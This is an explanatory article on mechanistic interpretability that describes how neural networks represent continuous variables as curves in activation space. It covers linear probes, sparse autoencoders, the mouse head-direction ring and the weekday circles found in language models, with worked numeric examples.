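# Activation manifolds: how neural networks represent a continuous variable as a curve

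## Activations, features and the one-direction-per-concept picture

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the network computes with them. In an activation manifold, the list changes smoothly as some property of the input changes smoothly, so the lists, plotted as points, trace a curve.

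The standard picture of how networks represent concepts works very well for whether a passage is in French, which is a yes-or-no matter apart from a few mixed cases. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a French feature in a small language model, along with thousands of other features of the same general kind. The picture fits less well for the number of characters so far on the current line, which can take many values, some closer together than others. A count of 42 is close to 43 and far from 97, and a model that has to predict where the line breaks needs something close to the number itself.

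The word "feature" is loose, and the people who use it admit as much. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines it as a property of the input or of some part of it, calls the idea fuzzy, and falls back on examples: this patch of an image contains a curve, this token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". (A token is the chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes as one unit.)

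### Points, directions and probes

An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position. A list of three numbers, such as (1.2, 0.4, 0.4), is a point in three-dimensional space. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so each of its activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where distances and angles follow the same formulas as in three dimensions.

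In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the running activation is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds a vector to it. If a token enters as (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) and the first layer adds (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), the next layer reads (1.2, 0.4, 0.4). Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, gives the example of a layer that detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present and adds a vector that carries "plays basketball".

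The usual way to check whether an activation contains a character count is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. With weights (10, −5, 20) and a constant of 3, the activation above gives 12 − 2 + 8 + 3 = 21, so the probe predicts 21 characters. Researchers fit the weights on activations for which they already know the answer. An accurate probe shows that the variable is linearly readable, but the activations may still lie on a curve. If a network stores the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), a probe that reads only the first entry recovers every value perfectly, even though the points lie on a parabola. The same thing happens in a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the character count could be predicted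 with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), although the counts do not lie on a line.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For the points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the squared distances from the centre sum to 40. The diagonal through (1, 1) accounts for 36 of that, or 90%, and the other diagonal for the remaining 4. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a few of these directions often reveal hidden structure.

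Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions point 120° apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is active, at strength 1, reading along each of the other two gives −0.5, and discarding negative readings removes this error. When the first two are both active at strength 1, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The method therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one time. High-dimensional spaces have far more room for directions that overlap only slightly.

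According to the linear representation hypothesis, as described in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. If "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "legal text" has the direction (0, 0, 1), then text that is strongly French and slightly legal might produce the activation 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5).

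There are two claims in there, and it pays to keep them apart. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line from the claim that a network's state is a sparse sum of representations. Chris Olah drew a similar distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and conceded that his team's own earlier definition had run the two together. What he cares about is that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Neither condition requires a feature to have only one dimension. (The vocabulary does not help. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts at least three things that researchers have meant by "linear representation".)

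The evidence for the hypothesis mostly bears on addition. It goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Networks that play the board game Othello provided a harder test. Researchers first found features in them that did not seem to correspond to directions, which counted against the hypothesis. Neel Nanda then found another way to interpret the same networks, in which the features were directions. His result supports the hypothesis, but Olah points out that experiments that read a property with a probe, or add a vector to change the output, concern a single property fixed in advance. They would give the same results if that property were one point on a curve.

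Under the strict one-direction picture, a network could represent a character count in two ways. The count could be the strength of a single feature, with 42 characters stored as a vector 42 units long, or each count could have its own direction, unrelated to those of neighbouring counts. If both options failed, that would be evidence against the claim that every representation lies along a line, but not against the claim about sums. Engels and colleagues report that discussion of an earlier version of their paper led interpretability researchers to a consensus on splitting the hypothesis into these two claims.

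### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, single neurons are poor units of study, and researchers have found this in practice. For example, one neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To separate the overlapping directions, researchers train a second, simple network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first.

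The encoder comes first. It takes an activation $x$, subtracts a constant, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds another constant, and sets every negative result to zero. This last operation is the ReLU:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of one SAE feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of fixed directions $d_i$, each of length 1:

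$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions so as to make the following sum small over a very large number of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to the total feature strength multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

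The three directions from the superposition example can serve as a toy dictionary. The encoder uses the same directions, with a constant of −0.3 for each feature, and $\lambda$ = 0.1. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 1.7, −1.3 and −1.3, which the ReLU turns into 1.7, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns (1.7, 0). The squared error is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.17, so the total loss is 0.26.

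Suppose the activation is (1, 1.73), which is as long as (2, 0) but points midway between two dictionary directions. To rebuild it exactly, the SAE has to use both directions at strength 2, for a penalty of 0.4. Rebuilding (2, 0) exactly takes only one direction at strength 2, for a penalty of 0.2. If activations like (1, 1.73) are common enough, training can reduce the average penalty by giving them a direction of their own.

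The decoder also presupposes what the method is looking for, because it assigns every feature a single direction and lets only the strength vary from input to input. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE as the inverse of the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis describes how activations are built from directions, and the SAE works backwards from activations to directions. The encoder adds an assumption about how concepts are separated. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU feature can only respond to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the design assumes that such a boundary separates each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each input, assume instead that each concept occupies its own angular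 sector.

So an SAE will return a list of directions whatever the shape of the data, and the list alone cannot show that the network uses directions as its basic units. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether features are the real components of a model or a convenient description after the fact, though they had some evidence that features are real components. When they trained two transformers from different random starting points, the typical SAE feature in one had a close match in the other (a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons). That makes it unlikely that the features are accidents of training. But two SAEs might well cut the same curve into similar pieces, so the match does not settle whether the features correspond to separate directions or to parts of a curve.

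### Tuning curves and the head-direction ring

Neuroscientists studied how neurons represent continuous variables long before transformers existed. Their basic tool is the tuning curve, which plots one neuron's activity against the value of a variable. A place cell, for example, fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, so its tuning curve is a bump over that location. It takes the joint activity of many place cells to specify where the animal is, and neuroscientists call this a population code.

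Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) raises the question of how many neurons a vision network needs to represent the orientation of a curve. One neuron could do it if its activity equaled the angle, or two neurons could hold the sine and cosine. Researchers instead found a family of about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction between variable coding, where a cell's activity follows the quantity, and value coding, where a cell responds to particular values of it.

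In a hypothetical population code, an animal has four neurons that prefer the headings 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each fires at 100 times the cosine of the angle between its preferred heading and the actual one, or not at all if the cosine is negative. At a heading of 30° the four rates are 87, 50, 0 and 0. At 40° they are 77, 64, 0 and 0. As the animal turns through a full circle, the list of rates traces a closed loop in four-dimensional space, and a single number, the heading, specifies the position on that loop.

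Head-direction cells in mammals are a real example of this. Each cell fires most when the head points a certain way, and theorists had predicted for two decades that the cells' joint activity would lie on a ring. Recordings from a small region of the mouse thalamus showed the ring directly in 2019. Counting each cell's spikes over roughly a tenth of a second gives one point in a space with one dimension per recorded cell (37, 22 and 10 cells in three of the mice). A method called persistent homology then grows balls around the points and records which holes in the merged shape survive across a wide range of ball sizes; it found one such hole, as expected for a ring.

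The analysis then fitted a closed curve through the cloud and labelled each point by its position along the curve, without using any information about which way the mouse was facing. The labels matched the measured head angle very closely, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction. Position on the ring also accounted for 94% of the covariation between neurons, so a second variable could explain little of it. PCA often missed the ring because the curve winds through too many dimensions to show up in the first few components.

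During REM sleep, without visual input, the activity stayed on the same ring, and states that left the ring tended to return to it. A system that settles onto a continuous set of states in this way is called a continuous attractor. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reviews the brain systems with concrete evidence for one. In non-REM sleep, the activity formed a cone instead of a ring, with the overall firing rate as a second variable.

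This geometry carries over to language models, where many units together represent one variable as a curve. It is more doubtful that the attractor does. Feedback over time keeps the brain's activity on the ring, whereas a transformer computes a token's activations in one pass through its layers, and the geometry alone doesn't imply that an activation off the curve would return to it.

### How the idea reached interpretability

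The first well-understood circles in artificial networks came from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that with twelve hours 9 + 5 = 2. Engels and colleagues trace the finding to Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that small networks trained on such sums arrange the input numbers in a circle when they generalise well. Later work showed how some of these networks use the circle to add numbers by adding their angles. With twelve hours, 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles sum to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks were trained only on sums that wrap around, which made a circle close to the natural solution. A large language model that handles ages, dates and line lengths along with many other tasks might have represented them quite differently.

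In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported a surprising pattern in a language model. They had expected features to be separate and one-dimensional, and to repel each other and so spread out evenly, but they found clumps of related features with similar directions. They suggested that one explanation might be that some features are higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", and that certain manifolds have no unique description as a finite set of one-dimensional features. They added that this might be why larger dictionaries kept splitting old features into finer ones.

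Bricken and colleagues only speculated about this, and their best-known case of splitting does little to support it. A dictionary of 512 directions contained one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a dictionary of 4,096 contained three. One of the three responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. These are categories, and nothing in the example varies smoothly. The researchers also became more confident in some version of the linear representation hypothesis.

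## What it means for activations to follow a curve

Bricken and colleagues offered "feature manifolds" as a guess, and nobody can test such a guess without a definition. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, supplies one that works for any network. Take the variable of interest, say the number of characters so far on the line, and call its value $v$. Everything else about the input, such as its language and topic, is the context $c$. The activation map returns the mean activation for that value in that context:

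$$\varphi(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\big(a \mid z = v,\ \text{everything else} = c\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $z$ is the variable. The formula takes a mean because inputs with the same value and context may still differ slightly. The manifold is the set of points $\varphi(v; c)$ as $v$ takes all its values and $c$ stays fixed. It consists of two points if the variable is whether a robot's gripper is open or closed, and it is a curve if the variable is a distance.

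The definition treats the map from the variable's values to activations as part of the geometry, along with the set of points. Two networks could represent a variable on the same circle, one with the values evenly spaced and the other with half of them bunched into a short arc. The bunched values would be harder to tell apart.

The definition allows the curve to differ between contexts. Suppose a network stores an angle $t$ at (cos $t$, sin $t$) in English text and at (−cos $t$, −sin $t$) in French text. The activations form a circle in each language. But if a researcher averages the activations for each angle over equal amounts of English and French text, every average is (0, 0) and the circle disappears.

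A common assumption rules this out. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the activation as the sum of a term that depends only on the variable and a term that depends only on everything else. A change of context then shifts the curve without turning or bending it. Modell also assumes that the variable and the rest of the input are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption for real text. If recent years in a dataset contain more songs and fewer books, the mean activation for a recent year includes slightly more of the component that represents songs. This bends the curve through the means for a reason unrelated to how the model represents time.

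### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold.

| Shape | Points | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | ($t$, 2$t$, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Open arc | (cos $t$, sin $t$, 0), $t$ from 0 to 3π/2 | 1 | 2 |
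| Circle | (cos $t$, sin $t$, 0), $t$ from 0 to 2π | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | ($t$, cos $t$, sin $t$) | 1 | 3 |

The arc and the circle have the same two dimensions, so these numbers do not fully describe a shape. On the circle the largest value sits next to the smallest, and on the arc the two are far apart. (The robot study found an arc for the angle of a wrist joint that cannot complete a full turn.)

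A manifold's embedding dimension determines how much room it takes up in a network. In Bhalla and colleagues' model of representations, superposition begins when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,000 straight-line features without overlap, but only 333 helices, because each helix needs three dimensions.

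Tuning curves also affect the embedding dimension. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains that when neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves, narrower bells produce a more sharply curved manifold, which needs more dimensions to capture most of its variance. In the extreme case, if each of ten values activates its own neuron, the smallest flat space containing all ten points has nine dimensions, although a single number still identifies each point.

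A plot can make a curve's embedding dimension look smaller than it is. Engels and colleagues had plotted the days of the week and the months of the year in the language model Mistral 7B using two principal components, and both appeared as circles. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plotted the same kind of data using three, and the loops also moved up and down along the third.

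### What a linear probe leaves open

A variable can be perfectly readable and still lie on a curve, as on the parabola earlier. The robot study uses a helix to show why this matters for changing a variable as well as reading it. Suppose a network stores $t$ at

$$\varphi(t) = (t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t)$$

A probe that returns the first coordinate recovers $t$ exactly. But the direction in which the activation moves as $t$ increases is the derivative (1, −sin $t$, cos $t$), which is (1, 0, 1) at $t$ = 0 and (1, 0, −1) at $t$ = π. Raising $t$ by adding a vector to the activation (steering) therefore requires knowing where the activation is on the curve.

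Ignoring this can cause a large error. At $t$ = π, the activation is (3.14, −1, 0). Adding (1, 0, 1), the direction that was right at $t$ = 0, gives (4.14, −1, 1), and the probe reads 4.14, as intended. But the point on the helix for 4.14 is (4.14, −0.54, −0.84), which is 1.9 units away, almost the full width of the helix. The last two coordinates also point in the same direction as they do at $t$ = 2.36, so a later layer that relied on them would respond as if $t$ had gone down.

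Adding a multiple of (1, 0, 0) instead raises the first coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, which also moves the activation off the curve. The activation lands back on the helix from every starting point only if the amount added corresponds to a whole number of turns. In general, adding multiples of one fixed vector can keep an activation close to a curve throughout its range only if the curve is nearly straight.

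Linear probes can also err in the opposite direction, understating how well a network represents a variable. When activations lie on a circle, a linear probe can recover the cosine and sine of the angle exactly, but not the angle itself, because no linear function of the two can jump from 360° back to 0°. For angles spread evenly around the circle, the best linear probe explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in the angle, even though the activations fully determine the angle.

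Knowing one function that a linear probe can read therefore doesn't determine the curve's shape, but knowing all of them nearly does. On the helix, a linear probe can produce any linear combination of a constant, $t$, cos $t$ and sin $t$, and nothing else. On a straight line, it can produce only a constant plus a multiple of $t$. Modell applied this idea to Llama 2-7b, an open language model, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Earlier work had shown that a linear probe can read the release date from the model's activations. Modell searched for every smooth function of the date that a linear probe could predict and found several, some of which the probe predicted better than the date itself. Suitable combinations of the top five roughly pick out single decades, which would be impossible if the activations followed a straight line, because a linear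 function on a line can't peak partway along it, such as in the 1970s.

### Feature fields

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, reach the same connection between shape and readable functions by another route. Most earlier work treats a feature as one number per input. A feature field is a whole function per input, defined over a space of possible values. If a network is unsure of a quantity, for example, the field could give a probability for each value the quantity might have. To extract a field, a linear field probe assigns every value $z$ its own probe vector $\Psi(z)$ and multiplies the activation by it:

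$$f(a, z) = \langle a, \Psi(z) \rangle$$

The probe vectors also trace a shape as $z$ varies. Yocum and colleagues prove that its geometry fully determines which functions are linearly representable for the field.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers fixed the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations lay along a curve. A linear field probe identified the mean with accuracy 0.87 at the earliest layer and 0.99 at the last. The researchers could also estimate the probe vector for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the vectors for means of 300 and 400, which would make little sense if the nine means were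 unrelated categories.

The curve of probe vectors need not resemble the curve of activations. The parabola ($t$, $t^2$) makes this easy to see. To score how well an activation fits the value $s$, multiply it by the probe vector (2$s$, −1) and subtract $s^2$:

$$2st - t^2 - s^2 = -(t - s)^2$$

The score is highest when $t = s$, as it should be. The probe vectors $(2s, -1)$ lie on a straight line, even though the activations lie on a parabola. Something similar seems to happen in Llama, where Sarfati and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the geometry of the probe vectors although the activations curve strongly.

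Activations on a straight line could also produce the 0.99, so it isn't evidence of a curve. If the activations lay at position $t$ on a line, a classifier that gives each value $s$ the score $2st - s^2$ would always pick the $s$ nearest to $t$. Better evidence of a curve comes from the PCA plots and the finding that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs of means further away.

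### Distance along the curve

Knowing every function that linear probes can read from the activations does not determine the distances between points on the curve. If a network stretched a circle into an ellipse, linear probes could still read exactly the same functions, but some neighbouring values would now be further apart than others. Modell and colleagues offer a theory of what these distances mean.

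A feature can be defined as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. A concept that is either present or absent has one value. The years of the twentieth century form an interval, and the distance between two years is their difference. The days of the year form a circle, with distance measured the shorter way round, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

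Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that each value of a feature matches exactly one direction in activation space, different values match different directions, and a small change in the value produces a small change in the direction. They also assume that the set of values is closed and bounded, which by a standard theorem makes the inverse mapping continuous too. The manifold then has the same topology as the feature, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, however much the network bends them. Under this hypothesis, the curve cannot cross itself, since two values would share a direction at the crossing. The direction also depends only on the value, not on the context $c$.

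Topology alone does not fix distances, so the theory adds a second hypothesis about cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For nearby values at distance $d$, it assumes that the cosine similarity of their directions equals $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero and is the same everywhere on the manifold. For two vectors $u$ and $w$ of length 1,

$$\|u - w\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, w)$$

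When $d$ is small, the cosine is approximately $1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, which gives

$$\|u - w\| \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$$

The length of every short step along the curve is therefore the distance between the values at its two ends, multiplied by the same constant. A path's length is the sum of its steps, so any path on the manifold is as long as the matching path through the values, times that constant. The shortest path between two points on the manifold therefore matches the shortest path between their values.

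The claim that cosine similarity encodes distance does not require the cosine similarity of two distant points to track the distance between their values. On a circle of radius 1, two opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the circle, and the theory concerns the distance along the circle.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours, years and dates. For colours and dates, they used a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. For years, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the part that concerns years. The colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. The dates also formed a loop, and the years formed a winding curve. To measure the order of the years along the curve, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and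 ranked the points by their distance from 1900 along these links. The ranking matched chronological order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Distances along the curve matched differences in the variable less consistently. For dates, path length along the manifold was nearly proportional to the number of days (a correlation of 0.97). For colours, the evidence of proportionality was weak. For years, path length was not proportional to the time between them, because recent years were further apart on the curve than early ones. Replacing the year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

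The logarithmic scale describes how GPT-2 spaces the years, but it is weak support for the theory. Any curve of finite length will match its variable perfectly if researchers can choose how to measure distance between the variable's values afterwards, because they can always use the distance along the curve. The test is informative only when the distance is fixed in advance, as it was for dates. Even for dates, the match appeared only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to a few principal components. They concede that the discarded components often showed clear structure, and suggest that the model's representation of similarity is richer than a simple circle. Their length estimates are also fragile, because one false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut, and they often had to remove such links by hand.

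### Strength turns a curve into a cone

A feature can have a strength as well as a value. For example, a passage may be about 1987 throughout or mention the year once in passing. In the version of the linear representation hypothesis that Modell and colleagues use, each feature present in an input contributes $\rho\, v$ to the activation, where $v$ is a unit vector that depends on the feature's value and $\rho > 0$ is its strength. If $v$ is the same for every value, the feature is an ordinary one-direction feature.

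If $v$ moves along a curve and $\rho$ varies too, the points fill a surface. For example, if the directions form the circle (cos $t$, sin $t$, 1)/√2, the surface is a cone, where the value determines the position around the cone and the strength determines the distance from the tip. Specifying a point on this surface takes two numbers, so its intrinsic dimension is two, as it was for the mouse's head-direction cells in non-REM sleep. Before measuring their curves, the researchers rescaled every vector to length 1, which collapses the cone back to a curve.

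If a network stored the character count as the length of a vector in a fixed direction, rescaling would send every count to the same point. In the theory, length represents only a feature's strength, so such a count would have to be described as a feature with one value and a varying strength. Modell's later model drops the strength term and allows vectors of any length, so it can treat the count as a value that varies along a line.

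### The word "manifold"

In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space near every point, so a one-dimensional manifold looks like a piece of a line near each of its points. A figure of eight is not a manifold because it doesn't look like a line at its crossing. A cone passes this test but is not smooth at its tip. Bhalla and colleagues adopt the strict, smooth definition as a working assumption, but they describe the word as "partly convention" and partly hope. In practice, they use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. They consider it an open problem whether real activations meet the strict definition.

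Experiments record only a finite number of points, which don't determine a unique curve because infinitely many smooth curves pass through any finite set. Many of the variables also come in whole steps. For example, the embedding model has a vector for "17th March" and another for "18th March", and the researcher draws the curve between them.

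## Telling a continuous variable from a set of discrete concepts

When a researcher draws a curve through separate points, the network may not represent anything between them. The days of the week are the best-known example. Engels and colleagues found that two language models place them in calendar order around a circle, and later papers often cite that circle as the typical activation manifold. But there are only seven days, so the circle is drawn through only seven groups of points. One can ask whether those points form a single two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane, but the answer turns out to be of very little help in determining whether the model stores anything between Monday and Tuesday.

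### Irreducible features

Any two features that vary in strength will fill a plane. If some passages are more French than others and some are more legal than others, the activations spread out in two dimensions, but nobody would call "French-legal" a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues wanted a definition that rules out such cases. They treat a feature $f$ as a function that assigns a short vector to each input on which it is active, and they ask whether some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ can split that vector into two parts:

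$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature is reducible if the split satisfies either of two conditions. It is separable if the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a mixture if, on some fraction $w$ of the inputs, $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies, while the remaining inputs lie elsewhere:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

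Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

A cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution is separable. If the cloud is a tilted ellipse, its two coordinates are correlated, but rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse removes the correlation. Because the distribution is normal, the uncorrelated coordinates are also independent.

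A one-hot code for dog breeds is a mixture, which means it splits into parts that never occur together. With three breeds, the code is (1, 0, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1, 0) for a beagle and (0, 0, 1) for a collie, so only one of the three numbers is nonzero for any dog.

Points spread uniformly around a circle are irreducible. The coordinates $x = \cos t$ and $y = \sin t$ are uncorrelated, because their product averages to zero over a full turn. They are still dependent, since $y$ must be 0 when $x = 1$, but must be 1 or −1 when $x = 0$. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because the circle looks the same after any rotation. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses it at two points at most, and those points have probability zero.

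Whether two variables count as separable under this definition depends on the texts as well as on the network. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair, but the places people write about cluster on continents, so the two are not quite independent in real text.

### Two indices

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any rotation can achieve between the two parts:

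$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one part provides about the other. It is zero for independent parts, so a high $S$ is evidence of irreducibility. To estimate it for a cloud of points in a plane, the researchers centred and rescaled the cloud, divided a square around it into a 40-by-40 grid, and counted the points in each cell. They repeated this for 1,000 rotation angles and kept the lowest estimate.

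The ε-mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits into a thin slab:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

The vector $v$ sets the slab's orientation and $c$ sets its position. With ε = 0.1, the slab's half-width is a tenth of the points' typical distance from its middle. A high $M$ means that one combination of coordinates is often close to zero, as in a mixture. The researchers searched for the best slab by gradient descent. A sharp boundary provides no useful gradient, because each point is either inside the slab or outside it, so they started with a blurred boundary and sharpened it over 10,000 steps.

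Neither score is enough on its own. A normally distributed cloud of points has an $M$ of 0.08, lower than a circle's, and only its near-zero separability index shows that it is reducible. There is also no agreed cut-off. Engels and colleagues label one synthetic example, with $M$ = 0.26 and $S$ = 0.25 bits, "irreducible", but their caption calls it probably separable. They concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

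### The search that found the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. Because of the sparsity penalty, a large SAE should cover a circle with many similar directions instead of rebuilding every point from the same two directions. So the researchers grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points.

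In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 SAE features into 1,000 groups. In three of these groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Ranked by $S \times (1 - M)$, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. An alternative ranking moved the months down to 105th. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the search produced about 2,700 groups, of which the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 by hand. They again found days and months, but no other group that was clearly both interpretable and irreducible. They could not say whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or exist but were missed by the method.

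This result was important in 2024 because the models had learned from ordinary text, not from modular arithmetic alone. Engels and colleagues also changed Mistral's answers to calendar questions by editing its weekday circle. Both models are now old and small, but the question raised by the circles is still relevant.

### Seven points are not yet a ring

Suppose a network stored the seven days of the week as seven exact points, evenly spaced around a circle. Under the strict definition this would be a mixture, because a line through any two of the points captures two-sevenths of the inputs. But if the days are equally common, $M$ is 2/7, or 0.29, compared with 0.22 for a perfectly uniform circle, and $S$ is 1.95 bits. By both indices, the seven points are more irreducible than the real weekday group in GPT-2, for which Engels and colleagues measured an $M$ of 0.475 and an $S$ of 0.95 bits.

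A one-hot code for seven equally common dog breeds also consists of seven points, but its $M$ is 6/7, or 0.86. The heptagon and the one-hot code arrange their points differently, but neither is continuous. The indices test whether a feature needs its dimensions jointly, as a heptagon does, but not whether the heptagon's sides represent anything.

The theory of Modell and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, since it predicts $m$ separate points for a feature with $m$ separate values. Their dates and years leave smaller gaps than the weekdays, but still leave gaps. They needed as many as ten links per point to trace the years in GPT-2, because with fewer links the graph split into disconnected pieces. This could mean that the activations for each year form a separate clump, but a few isolated points would also disconnect the graph.

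In Mistral, the weekday circle has an extra group of points for the word "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the circle of months has one for "winter" between December and January. These groups are only weak evidence that the model represents intermediate values, because "weekend" has its own meaning, related to both days, and could be an eighth discrete concept just as well as a halfway value.

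### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues acknowledged the problem, describing the days and months as clustered at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. So they looked for inputs that should fall in between. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations from layer 30 of 32 in the plane that best separates the seven days. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" showed a similar pattern.

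The plots show that the points shifted in the right direction, which is weaker evidence than the researchers needed to conclude that the model can map intermediate quantities to their expected place on the circle. They did not compare the size of the shift with what a continuous clock would require. They also had no control phrases, so adding any words at all might have caused an equally large shift.

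In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether an activation's angle on the weekday circle encodes time continuously. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 hours, and measured how far each activation had rotated from the average position for its day. If the encoding were continuous, each day would take up a seventh of the circle, about 51°, and hours close to midnight would be more than 20° from the middle of that arc. The largest shift was 6.3°. As Engels and colleagues had reported, early hours shifted activations toward the previous day and late hours toward the next, but phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

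The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The direction along which activations varied most with the time of day was nearly perpendicular to that plane, at 88°, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside it. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". When they moved the activation along the circle towards the next or previous day, the predicted hour barely changed. When they moved it equally far along the part of the early-to-late direction that lies off the circle, the prediction shifted by one to two hours. This is strong evidence that the gaps between weekdays on the circle do not represent the time of day, at least in this model.

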